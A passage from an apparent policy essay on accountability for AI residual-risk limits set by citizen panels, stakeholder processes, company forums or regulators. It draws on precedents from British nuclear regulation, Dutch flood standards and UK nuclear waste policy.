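That last question is a fairly good test of whether an inconsistency is an error. Most people who learned that they had set the same limit for 1,000 and 100,000 deaths would probably want to change one of them. A few might not, perhaps because they think any mass-casualty attack would do its worst damage by destroying public trust. An analyst who disagreed would then have to argue with that reason.

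The discursive dilemma is different because every member could look at the full table of votes and still stand by all of their own. Professional judges can produce the same pattern, so neither the dilemma nor a voting cycle proves that ordinary people can't reason about risk. Both are good reasons to choose the voting rule and the order of votes before anyone knows how they will affect the outcome.

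Disagreement between panels is harder to judge. Residents of Boulder and Colorado Springs may care about different things, and nobody has shown that one city's values are the right ones. But if the gap between them widens after each group has deliberated only among its own members, the increase probably reflects the makeup of the groups. Researchers could test this by letting each group hear the other's best arguments and seeing how much of the gap remains.

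Large variation between decisions can be unfair even if each one is defensible. A company that pays $5 million for the same conduct that cost another company $250,000 can complain that it was merely unlucky with its jury. Two developers with equally dangerous models could make the same complaint if different panels had set their limits. A single national panel would treat the developers alike, but it would hide the variation, since nobody would find out what a second panel would have chosen.

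People who set limits by calculation also disagree by large factors, but they can trace a disagreement to a particular number. Panels could make their disagreements traceable too by recording separate votes on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how much risk is acceptable. If one panel then chose a limit of 1 in 10,000 and another chose 1 in a million, a regulator could check whether they valued the benefits of AI differently or one had heard more frightening testimony.

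## When nobody answers for what a deliberating group decides

Suppose a state adopts an annual risk limit of 1 in 10,000 set by a citizen panel, and a developer releases a model that meets it. Two years later, somebody uses the model to shut down the state's hospitals. The governor says that ordinary people chose the limit, the developer says that it complied, and the panel has long since disbanded. Perhaps nobody made a mistake, since a 1-in-10,000 risk does sometimes come true, but the patients have nobody to question or vote out.

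### Four tests of accountability

Somebody answers for a decision on residual risk if people know who made it, the decider has published the reasons for it, somebody else has the power to reverse it, and the decider faces consequences for bad judgment but not for bad luck. The reasons have to be published because otherwise nobody can tell whether a bad outcome came from bad judgment or bad luck.

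| | Known decider | Published reasons | Power to reverse | Consequences for the decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen panel | The panel, though members often vote in secret | Usually a report | The authority, if the panel only advises | Almost none |
| Stakeholder panel | Known organisations, but unclear who conceded what | Sometimes | The authority that convened it | Some loss of reputation |
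| Company forum | Unnamed staff, after the forum ends | A summary | The company | Few |
| Regulator's calculation | A named agency | Usually, with figures | Courts and legislators | Officials can lose their posts |
| Developer's own calculation | The company | Rarely with figures | Mostly the company | Lawsuits, fines, lost customers |

The regulator answers for its decisions best, at least in a country with working courts. When the FAA changed its limits for rocket launches, it published its answers to companies' objections. American courts can strike down a federal rule if the agency's reasons are arbitrary, and voters can replace the politicians who appoint the agency's head. But an official who approves a model that kills people may lose her job, while one who blocks a model that would have saved as many lives probably won't.

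A developer has more to lose than a panel, but outsiders have little power over the risk limit the developer picks. California, for example, can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework but not for writing a lax one.

Citizen panels are weakest at making their members face consequences for what they decide, and this is partly deliberate. People who don't need to win re-election or please an employer can say what they think. Courts likewise don't punish jurors for a bad verdict, but a judge can reduce an excessive award and the losing side can appeal. A panel on AI risk could work in a similar way if an elected body adopted the panel's risk limit in its own name and answered for it afterwards.

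### Lafont's objection

Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that giving panels the power to decide would make the political system as a whole less legitimate. A panel's authority is supposed to come from its resemblance to the public, but deliberation is meant to change its members' minds.

Suppose 60% of the public and 60% of a panel want a limit of one in a million. After the panel hears two weekends of evidence, only 30% of its members still do, and it chooses one in 10,000. A resident who wants one in a million now has to accept the judgement of people who no longer think as she does. Lafont calls this blind deference, since the resident hasn't heard what persuaded the panel's members, didn't choose them and can't remove them.

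In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to her critics, Lafont (2020) distinguishes political, reflective and informational senses of the phrase. The panel could deal with the informational kind by publishing its evidence and debates. But a resident who has read all of it still has no control over the decision, so the political kind remains.

One reply from defenders of selection by lot, in Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), is to pair a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one. The public could then examine a measure when it reached the elected house, and vote against the politicians who passed it. This would work, but mainly because it gives the final decision to people who can lose an election, which concedes much of Lafont's point.

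The political theorist Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, instead criticises the alternative, full endorsement. If Lafont wants everybody to endorse every law fully, no law has ever met that standard. People often defer to others without doing it blindly, because they judge whom to trust and how far. The resident might trust the panel on how bad a hospital shutdown is and ignore its opinion of a software filter, which seems a reasonable way to treat advice. But if the panel's number is binding, she can't decide how far to defer to it.

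The objection is therefore much stronger against a panel that decides than against one that advises, and Lafont herself accepts several political uses of panels. Its strength also depends on what the panel would replace. At present the public mostly defers to the developers, whom it didn't choose either and who publish less than most panels do. Moving the decision from a company to a panel wouldn't reduce the public's control, though moving it from a regulator that answers to an elected government might.

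### What a sponsor can control

Even a panel that only advises can mislead people if its sponsor steers it. "Citizenwashing" means creating the appearance of public involvement without seriously considering what the public says. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, report on two panels whose sessions they attended. In 2023 the European Commission gathered 150 people from across the EU to discuss virtual worlds, and in 2024 the Belgian government gathered 60 Belgians to discuss AI.

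A sponsor's control over a deliberation starts with choosing the question. The Commission asked what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left no obvious place for somebody who didn't want the EU to develop them at all. A developer could do the same by asking which safeguards should accompany a model's release, since every answer presupposes a release.

The sponsor also chooses the evidence. The panel on virtual worlds watched a promotional video from the carmaker Renault and heard no critical reply. Experts answered participants' questions at the end of the weekend, and an improvisational theatre troupe told jokes between the answers. In the last session, one participant was still asking what the metaverse was.

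The Belgian panel heard from more than 40 experts but not from trade unions or digital rights groups. Its organisers gave no initial briefing but circulated a list of films and books, including books by Microsoft's president and by the head of its AI division. After the early sessions, they thought participants had become too critical of AI, so they changed the speakers for the final session to "re-balance" the discussion. An organiser could do this in good faith, but it is still a serious problem because the organisers had decided in advance roughly what a balanced conclusion would look like.

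Finally, the sponsor controls what happens to the result. The EU's institutions had agreed on the AI Act two months before the Belgian panel first met, so the panel could not affect the Act's main terms. The panel produced nine broad "visions", which the organisers described as a message to society as well as to politicians. In its later policy paper on virtual worlds, the Commission mentioned the other panel's 23 recommendations mostly where they supported its own arguments.

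Petit and Oleart conclude that both panels served to build support for policies that suited large technology companies. This is harder to establish than the individual incidents, because Petit and Oleart are open critics of this kind of panel and nobody knows what the same people would have recommended after a different briefing. Participants may simply have agreed with EU policy. But only one of the 23 recommendations mentioned penalties for companies, and only one mentioned binding law. A panel that had heard from a union or a privacy campaigner might well have proposed more such measures.

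### A thousand participants in Brussels

The closest thing to a stakeholder panel on residual risk has been the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which providers write their own risk tiers. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting it in September 2024, and some 1,000 participants could comment in plenary sessions and workshops, according to Euronews (2025). The participants came from industry, campaign groups and universities. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions three ways of commenting: a survey, working-group meetings and workshops for model providers.

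Those separate workshops drew complaints. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had used them to weaken the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". In June the same groups alleged in a complaint to the European Ombudsman that consultancies the Commission had hired to help with the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

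Civil society participants also objected to the content. In 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025), they complained that the third draft let providers choose whether to consider some risks and mentioned fundamental rights only for information.

Towards the end of the drafting, the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access, according to Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Members of the European Parliament then protested that nobody had consulted Parliament about significant late changes, although most providers had reportedly received the full final draft (letter quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). The industry lobby group CCIA Europe also criticized the final text, calling it too prescriptive,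 and Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* had earlier described the work as rushed and urged Parliament to get involved.

Complaints from both sides don't prove that the result was fair. Model providers have a decent claim to extra meetings, since they know which tests are feasible and have to apply the rules. But a campaigner who commented through the survey couldn't see what the companies had requested in private, so couldn't respond to it.

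The process has a mixed record on the four tests. The Commission named the experts and published successive drafts. It had the power to reject the experts' work, but confirmed the finished Code as adequate in the summer of 2025. But if a provider's tiers turn out to be far too lax, the experts can say they only wrote the framework, the provider can say it followed the Code, and the Commission can say signing was voluntary.

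### What OpenAI and Meta did with the answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes how the company consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI decided which to accept through an internal review.

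OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants*, the preferences it did not adopt concerned erotica and political content tailored to the user. OpenAI had a fair reason for caution about the political content. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a persuasive message that seems harmless in one conversation could be dangerous in ten million. So an accountable company can decline to follow a forum's preferences, but it needs to let somebody else check its reasons, and here the reviewers were OpenAI's own staff.

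OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it listed "legitimacy concerns" about a process with so many automated steps.

Meta's forums involve more discussion than OpenAI's exercise did, and two of them have been larger. Meta (2024) said in April of that year that its teams were reviewing the results of its 2023 forum on chatbots. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, Meta credits that forum with influencing notices that tell users about AI activity, its approach to chatbot memory and a more neutral default manner for AI agents. An earlier forum on harassment in virtual reality contributed to a tool that detects and mutes speech.

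After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to disclose more about how it used the results, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* announced calls to tell past participants what had resulted from their views. That is more than most sponsors do. But Meta's account of the 2025 forum on AI agents reports findings but no resulting change. Even where Meta names a change, outsiders can't tell whether the company's designers would have made it anyway. For example, participants mostly wanted chatbots to remember past conversations, which is also convenient for a company that sells personalised products.

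Meta looks for forum topics that affect a whole area of governance and "not just a single product". That criterion rules out asking a forum whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

The political theorist Landemore advised OpenAI on a 2023 programme that paid ten teams to develop methods of public input. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she writes that the programme never came close to what the company's reach could support. She also criticises Anthropic, which had 1,000 Americans help draft principles in 2023 but wrote its January 2026 constitution with a small internal team and a few outside experts. Neither company broke a binding promise. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes* notes that OpenAI had described its programme as a complement to regulation, not a substitute. A company can end a voluntary consultation whenever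 it likes, and the participants have no way to object.

### A promise to pass proposals on "without filter"

Governments have also found it hard to keep their promises about panels. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron set up the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, in which 150 people chosen by lot looked for ways to cut France's emissions by 40% by 2030. He promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or to a referendum (Morrow, 2021, *French citizens' climate team judges government in final session*). *Deliberating on Climate Action* reports that the members approved 149 measures and Macron committed to 146.

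Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* that by 2025 France had implemented 20% of the convention's recommendations as written and another 51% in modified form. If those percentages apply to all 149 measures, about 30 were implemented as written, 76 were modified and 43 were not implemented. They consider this a bigger impact than people generally assume, and add that some of the ideas had not been part of political debate before the convention. The convention's members were less impressed, giving the government's response an average mark of about 3 out of 10 at their last meeting, in February 2021.

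How good the record is depends on how much change counts as "modified". If a panel proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI, the government could enact 1 in 1,000 and claim to have implemented a modified version of the proposal, while allowing a hundred times the risk.

Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, says the state made a promise it could not keep. A president can send a bill to parliament but can't oblige its members to pass it, and ministers had many chances to rewrite proposals on the way. When a proposal was weakened, the president, ministers and members of parliament could therefore easily blame one another.

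Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred recommendations based on incentives to those based on regulation, and responded more to detailed ones. If a panel recommended a numerical limit on residual risk, these findings would conflict on how the government would respond, because such a limit is about as detailed as a recommendation can be but is also regulation.

### People outside the country

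Only people in the country that made a bad decision have these remedies. If an American panel sets the risk limit for a model, and someone uses that model to make a pathogen that causes an epidemic in Kenya, Kenyans can't vote against the politicians who adopted the limit. Their government could ban the model, but that would do little against a pathogen made elsewhere.

Company forums do better at including foreigners. Meta's forum on virtual reality covered 32 countries, and about two-thirds of OpenAI's participants lived outside the United States, although all of them had to read English. But these forums are also subject to the weakest outside control, so foreign participants can speak but cannot hold anyone to the result.

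Some campaigners want a world panel. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* describes a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that began in September 2024 with the backing of Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. A panel of 100 that matched the world's population would have about four Americans, and the panel would probably discuss companies that only American authorities could shut down.

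Landemore proposes a faster start, in which AI companies would use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months. People would then test the resulting draft in online deliberation, and national assemblies and a global one would follow if time allowed. She admits that this raises an accountability problem. If one company's model summarised everybody's answers, no independent party could check the summary, and models tend to underrepresent the range of moral views in the world. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the final text would bind governments only by embarrassing those that ignored it.

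A more modest step is to let foreigners challenge a national decision. Anyone in the world can already comment on a proposed American federal rule, and the agency has to respond to significant objections. A Kenyan health ministry could use that procedure to point out that a calculation had left out deaths abroad, though it would have no vote on the decision.

### A duty to answer

The German-speaking Community of Belgium, a region of fewer than 80,000 people often called East Belgium, has tried to use legislation to stop recommendations from being ignored. Since 2019 it has had a permanent citizens' council of 24 people drawn by lot. The council chooses subjects, convenes separate citizens' assemblies to discuss them, and follows up on the results. A parliamentary committee and the responsible minister must reply publicly to each recommendation and give reasons if they reject it.

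Under this arrangement, the sponsoring government no longer decides alone which question the citizens discuss, and it can't quietly shelve their answer. An elected parliament still makes the final decision, which also meets much of Lafont's objection.

The procedure has worked well enough to continue through several assemblies, on subjects such as care, inclusive schooling and housing. Its effect on policy is harder to judge. A minister can satisfy the duty by replying that a measure is already planned or too expensive, and parliament might have passed some of the measures it adopted without an assembly. East Belgium's politicians also know many of their constituents, and no company there threatens to move its laboratories abroad. A government facing a large AI developer might reject the most important recommendations, even if it answered all of them.

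The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed something broader in 1997, for American health insurers deciding which treatments to cover. They thought that people would never agree on a principle for rationing care, but could agree on a fair procedure. It has four conditions:

- Publicity: the decider publishes each decision and the reasons for it.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on the problem.
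- Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the decider revises it in the light of new evidence.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the decider meets the other three conditions.

A decider could pass the four tests of accountability while publishing terrible reasons, so the relevance condition also tests the reasons themselves. A developer that released a risky model to raise its share price would fail this condition. A developer that argued "a competitor will release the same thing next month" would be a harder case, because the competitor's release affects how much harm a delay would prevent, and fair-minded people could disagree about whether that should count.

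The conditions apply as easily to a calculation as to a panel. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments for the health service to fund, drew on them for its procedures. It uses cost-effectiveness models, publishes its reasoning and hears appeals. In 2008 the drug company Eisai argued in court that NICE had restricted an Alzheimer's drug based on a spreadsheet that outsiders could read but not run. The Court of Appeal agreed that this was unfair because the company couldn't test how different assumptions changed the result. NICE then released a working version but kept the restriction until a review in 2011.

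Eisai won the right to check the calculation, but the result did not change at first. For AI, the same rule would let a critic change the assumed number of attackers in a developer's risk model and see whether the residual risk still met the limit. Some inputs would have to stay confidential, because a list of ways past a model's safeguards is useful to attackers. An independent reviewer with security clearance would have to check those inputs instead.

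## Combined procedures used for nuclear power, floods and nuclear waste

Long before the question arose for AI, some governments combined calculation with public debate to decide how much residual risk was acceptable. Britain did this for nuclear power and nuclear waste, and the Netherlands did it for floods. In each case specialists estimated the risks and others helped decide how much risk was acceptable, but the three procedures divided this work differently.

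### Britain's limits for nuclear power

The ALARP rule began with *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner's widow sued after an unsupported stretch of underground road collapsed on her husband. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board had never made this comparison, and it lost. In 1974 Parliament applied a similar duty to employers in general, with the words "so far as is reasonably practicable".

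An employer can use this rule to work out when to stop spending on safety, but not whether the remaining risk is too high. There was no agreed public answer for reactors. Government inspectors had published principles for judging designs in 1979, but the state electricity board had its own criteria. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the nuclear safety regulator, said the two didn't always match. Sir Frank Layfield pointed this out after chairing the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor planned for the Suffolk coast. He thought the evaluation of risk should be based on public opinion, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. He therefore recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk for public, expert and parliamentary comment.

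HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it wrote for the general public. HSE believed that the people who bear a risk should have the final judgement on whether it is tolerable and are entitled to good technical advice. Many experts at the time disagreed, believing that ordinary people couldn't grasp risk figures or that discussing them would only stir up objections. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, asked for comments by 6 May and by late July had received them from only 24 organisations and individuals, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament. A second public inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset, then examined the limits closely, and HSE revised them in 1992.

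| Yearly risk of death | What HSE used it for | What HSE compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most a worker should face | Coal-face miners, roofers and offshore oil workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | The average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | A benchmark for new nuclear power stations | The limit proposed after the Hinkley Point inquiry |
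| 1 in 1 million | The level below which a risk is broadly acceptable | Electrocution at home |

HSE first looked at workers and found that hardly any large group in British industry accepted a yearly risk above about 1 in 1,000, apart from fishermen and a few small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots. It then reasoned that the limit for the public had to be at least ten times lower. HSE did not derive the factor of ten from statistics, and it could have defended a factor of five or 50 in much the same way.

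The Hinkley Point inquiry did change one of HSE's risk figures. Its chairman, Michael Barnes, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for members of the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the ceiling for industry generally, but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations because they could meet it. Barnes also proposed a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to a plant's workers. HSE declined to make that a standard because the average depends on who is included. For example, an operator could halve it by counting as many office staff as reactor staff.

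ALARP applies on a sliding scale between the upper and lower limits. An operator whose risk is just below the upper limit has to meet the full test of gross disproportion, while one near the lower limit might not have to spend anything. An operator above the upper limit has to reduce the risk even if doing so would put it out of business.

The British limit on individual risk corrects one of the worst faults of a plain expected-harm test, which lets large benefits to many people justify a very high risk to a few. The hypothetical chemical laboratory exposed its 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of 1 in 100, which is 100 times the limit, and no benefit to the other ten million people could make that acceptable. Operators also cannot choose their own limit. They estimate the risk, but they must satisfy the inspectors, who can refuse a licence.

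HSE had more trouble with large accidents, so it looked at two possible disasters on the Thames that society already guarded against. The industrial plants at Canvey Island had, after safety improvements, about a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE inferred that people tolerate at most a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a major disaster, and might reasonably demand a lower chance from nuclear power because they can choose to do without it.

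In 1988 HSE suggested limiting the risk from a whole programme of reactors to one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it preferred a limit for each plant, partly because governments would decide on new stations one at a time. A limit for each plant is easier to administer, but 20 plants that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of an accident together have a 1-in-5,000 chance. HSE accepted that there must be some maximum number of reactors and left that number to a "very broad estimate" of the total risk. It also left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

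The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has since taken over from HSE. Its numerical targets for accidents aren't legal limits, and ONR traces them to arguments at public inquiries and to policy statements. A company that wants to build a reactor calculates its risks and compares them with the targets. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* does this, using design objectives that correspond to the broadly acceptable level.

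The public took part in these procedures, but only in a limited way. Two dozen comments aren't a representative sample of the population, and a planning inquiry mostly attracts people who already have a position. The limits also rest partly on the risks that miners and roofers put up with, which they may not have chosen freely.

### The British argument about caution

The framework has lasted almost 40 years, and the present dispute is about how regulators apply it. In November 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, reported that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and blamed much of this on excessive caution. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk.

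The government's response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), keeps HSE's framework but criticises the nuclear sector for becoming too cautious in interpreting it. Its example is a target of 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year for the radiation dose a member of the public receives from a nuclear site. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources.

HSE's 1992 figures for workers put the risk of death from 1 mSv at about 1 in 20,000. If risk is proportional to dose, as regulators assume, 0.02 mSv carries a risk of one in a million, which is the broadly acceptable level. By the same arithmetic, the ordinary 2.6 mSv carries a risk of about 1 in 7,700, more than any plant may impose on its neighbours, so engineers understandably find the target strict. The UK government goes further and claims that the target leads to upgrades with no health benefit. That can't be true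 under the proportional model, which the government is keeping, because every reduction in dose prevents some expected harm. The government presumably means that the benefit is too small to justify the price.

So the government promised that an expert panel would define the framework's terms for the nuclear sector by June 2026, and that legislation would define "grossly disproportionate". At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the clarifications on risk were more than 90 days late. The taskforce wanted to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. According to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, the change would follow a court's earlier criticism of the gross disproportion test as an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. In the earlier example,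 ALARP with a factor of three required a developer to buy a safeguard that cost $150 million and prevented $100 million of harm. Under a proportionality test, the developer might not have to buy it, and residual risk would then rise without any change to the published limits.

The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, in *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?*, worry about ministers steering a regulator that is supposed to be independent of them. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone object instead, in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. HSE had left that comparison to Parliament and the public, but its procedure doesn't ensure that anyone makes it. The public is still consulted on the details. ONR took comments on its revised safety principles for eight weeks over the summer, and the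 final version is due in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026).

### Dutch dikes

In early 1953 a storm surge broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The mathematician David van Dantzig then calculated how high a dike should be by treating it as an investment. Under his approach, the country should keep raising a dike until the next centimetre costs more than the flood damage it is expected to prevent.

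In a simplified version of his calculation, the dike is high enough when the expected yearly loss from flooding falls to

L = k × r / a

where k is the cost of an extra metre, r is the interest rate and a measures how quickly the chance of a flood falls with height. Suppose an extra metre costs €115 million and makes a flood ten times less likely, which gives a = 2.3, and the interest rate is 4%. Then L is €2 million a year. To check this, one more centimetre costs €1.15 million and lowers the chance of a flood by about 2.3%, which saves €46,000 a year. At 4% interest, that yearly saving is worth 25 times as much today, or €1.15 million, so the centimetre only just pays for itself. If a flood would do €10 billion of damage, an expected loss of €2 million a year corresponds to a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000.

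Van Dantzig's solution returned the dike to the same probability of flooding each time the country raised it. Eijgenraam (2009), in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, showed that this is wrong in a growing economy, where the expected loss should stay within a fixed range. Suppose a 1 in 5,000 chance of flooding each year means an expected loss of €2 million a year. If the land behind the dike doubles in value, the chance must fall to 1 in 10,000 to keep the expected loss the same. A government that kept the limit at 1 in 5,000 would let the expected loss grow as the land gained value.

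By 2008 the legal standards were decades old, and an official committee recommended making them at least ten times stricter because population and wealth had grown since 1953. The work would have cost an estimated €11.5 billion. An earlier study had found the standards along the Rhine and Meuse efficient on average, though Kind (2014) notes that this needed confirming. The government asked a research group for a more objective answer. In *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues (2014) calculated that higher standards were worth their cost in only three regions, which would receive two-thirds of the benefits of the proposed improvements. They also varied the uncertain inputs at random many times, and the recommendation held up. The cheaper plan saved about €7.8 billion. In 2012 the responsible minister accepted the results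 as a basis for legislation.

The cost-benefit optimum gives a sparsely populated area weak dikes, because there is little property behind them to protect. The standards that parliament adopted, in force since January 2017, therefore add a minimum level of protection. By 2050, nobody living behind the main flood defences should face more than a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood. The government also considered where a single flood could kill a great many people.

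The table shows how the minimum and the optimum combine for two invented areas, with the same dike costs as before. The individual limit is 1 in 100,000 divided by the share of residents that a flood would kill.

| | Village polder | City |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from a flood | €500 million | €20 billion |
| Share of residents a flood would kill | 5% | 0.5% |
| Highest yearly chance under the individual limit | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
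| Cost-benefit optimum | 1 in 250 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Standard, taking the stricter | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The individual limit gives the villagers a dike that the calculation alone would not justify. In the city, the calculation results in a stricter standard than the individual limit does, and the extra protection goes where it prevents the most damage. If the city has 500,000 residents, a flood would kill 2,500 people at once, and the government could make the standard even stricter for that reason.

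Of the three procedures, this one has the clearest division of labour. Economists and engineers estimated the costs and probabilities, the government proposed the minimum as a matter of fairness, and parliament was accountable for the result. It is also the least deliberative, because citizens took part mostly through their elected representatives and the value of a life was still hidden among the inputs to the cost-benefit analysis.

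Floods were probably an easier case than most. According to Eijgenraam, 11 million people, two-thirds of the population, are in areas vulnerable to serious flooding. The people at risk are largely the people who pay for the dikes and elect the parliament, and no company profits from keeping the dikes low.

### Choosing what to do with nuclear waste

Britain had been looking for a long-term way to manage its most radioactive waste since the 1970s. The industry's waste agency picked a site in Cumbria, but in 1997 the government refused permission even for an underground laboratory there. In 2003 ministers asked a new independent body, the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM), for recommendations that would protect people and the environment and also "inspire public confidence", in the words of the UK government's account of the exercise.

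CoRWM narrowed the possibilities to three options with 14 variants, including long-term storage and burial deep underground (geological disposal). In December 2005, groups of specialists scored each option in five workshops, according to the Royal Society. They used multi-criteria analysis, which gives each option separate scores for criteria such as safety, cost and flexibility, then combines the scores using weights for how much each criterion matters.

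The weights can decide the result. Suppose specialists score disposal 90 out of 100 for safety over thousands of years but only 30 for flexibility, because buried waste is hard to retrieve. They score storage 40 for safety and 85 for flexibility. If safety gets 70% of the weight, disposal scores higher, 72 to 53.5. If safety gets 40%, storage scores higher, 67 to 54. A nuclear physicist has no special knowledge of which weights are right. For the weights, CoRWM drew on discussions with citizen panels, people who lived near nuclear sites and interest groups.

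The members then put the scores aside and made an overall judgement of the options, in case the arithmetic had missed something. Both methods favoured geological disposal over indefinite storage, and CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) recommended disposal, with safe storage until a site was ready. The agreement is reassuring, but a separate group that had never seen the scores would have been a better check, because the same people took part in both and knew the scores when they made their overall judgement.

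In *Waste management options*, the Royal Society found most of the scores reasonable but had misgivings about how CoRWM had summarised them. It also pointed out that many of the options weren't alternatives, since waste can be stored first and moved underground later. Ranking the options separately hides that possibility, although the final recommendation combined storage with underground disposal. In *The long-term management of radioactive waste*, the Society urged CoRWM to engage more effectively with scientists in its last months, which suggests that a committee can neglect experts even while it works hard to include the public.

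CoRWM produced a national policy that governments still uphold, which decades of technical work had failed to do. Its division of labour kept laypeople from having to guess technical facts and specialists from passing off their own values as technical facts. But the policy of burying the waste did not settle where to bury it. On CoRWM's advice, the government relied on communities to volunteer, under a framework also called *Managing Radioactive Waste Safely*. In January 2013 two borough councils in west Cumbria voted to continue the search, but the county council voted to stop it, which ended the attempt. The government started again in 2018. Lincolnshire's county council pulled out in 2025, leaving two areas in Cumbria. Britain still has no disposal site 20 years after the report.

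This may be a consequence of taking consent seriously rather than a failure of deliberation. Most people who discussed the national options didn't expect to live beside a repository, whereas the volunteers would. A right to withdraw protects the volunteers in a way that a panel's vote or a favourable calculation could not. It doesn't remove the risk, because most of the waste is at Sellafield in Cumbria, where residents live with it whether or not anyone builds a repository. CoRWM continues as an expert committee that advises governments and scrutinises their plans, under terms of reference published in March 2026 (DESNZ's *Committee on Radioactive Waste Management terms of reference* (2026)).

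### Two general models

In *Public participation in decision making* (1993), the German risk sociologist Ortwin Renn and his colleagues described a similar division of labour. Interest groups first list all their concerns, which the organisers arrange into a "value tree" of general aims and specific criteria. Experts then estimate how each policy option would perform on each criterion. They work in small groups, compare their answers, defend the unusual ones and record the range where they can't agree. Finally, randomly chosen citizens study the results, decide how much each criterion matters and recommend an option.

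For the hospital shutdowns discussed earlier, a patients' group might add delayed operations to the list, and a developer might add the loss of a useful medical model. Security experts would estimate the chance of a shutdown under several safeguards. A panel would then choose among the safeguards without having to guess how skilled the attackers are.

Renn's procedure removes one source of the contradictory votes in the panel of Ana, Ben and Chloe. Chloe disagreed with the other two about the probability. Experts would now supply that figure, and the panel would vote only on whether a risk of that size was acceptable. But two citizen panels could still weigh the same estimates differently, and somebody would still have to decide which end of the experts' range to plan for, which is partly a question of values.

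The fixed order is also a problem because a citizen on the final panel may ask about a harm that no interest group listed, when the experts are no longer available to study it. The US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, addressed this problem in *Understanding Risk* (1996). It criticised the usual practice of having scientists finish a risk assessment and then explain it to the public. It recommended an "analytic-deliberative process", in which discussion and analysis alternate. Officials, scientists and affected people first discuss which harms to study. Analysts then report back, and the discussion may lead them to study something else. For the Council, good science therefore had to be both accurate and relevant to what people are worried about.

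The United States used a combined procedure to set limits for drinking water. Chlorine kills germs but forms by-products that may cause cancer, so a stricter limit on by-products could mean more infections. In the early 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency negotiated new rules with water companies, states, health officials and environmental groups. The negotiators found that they lacked the data for a final answer, so they agreed on initial limits and on a rule that made large water systems collect the missing data before anyone set stricter limits.

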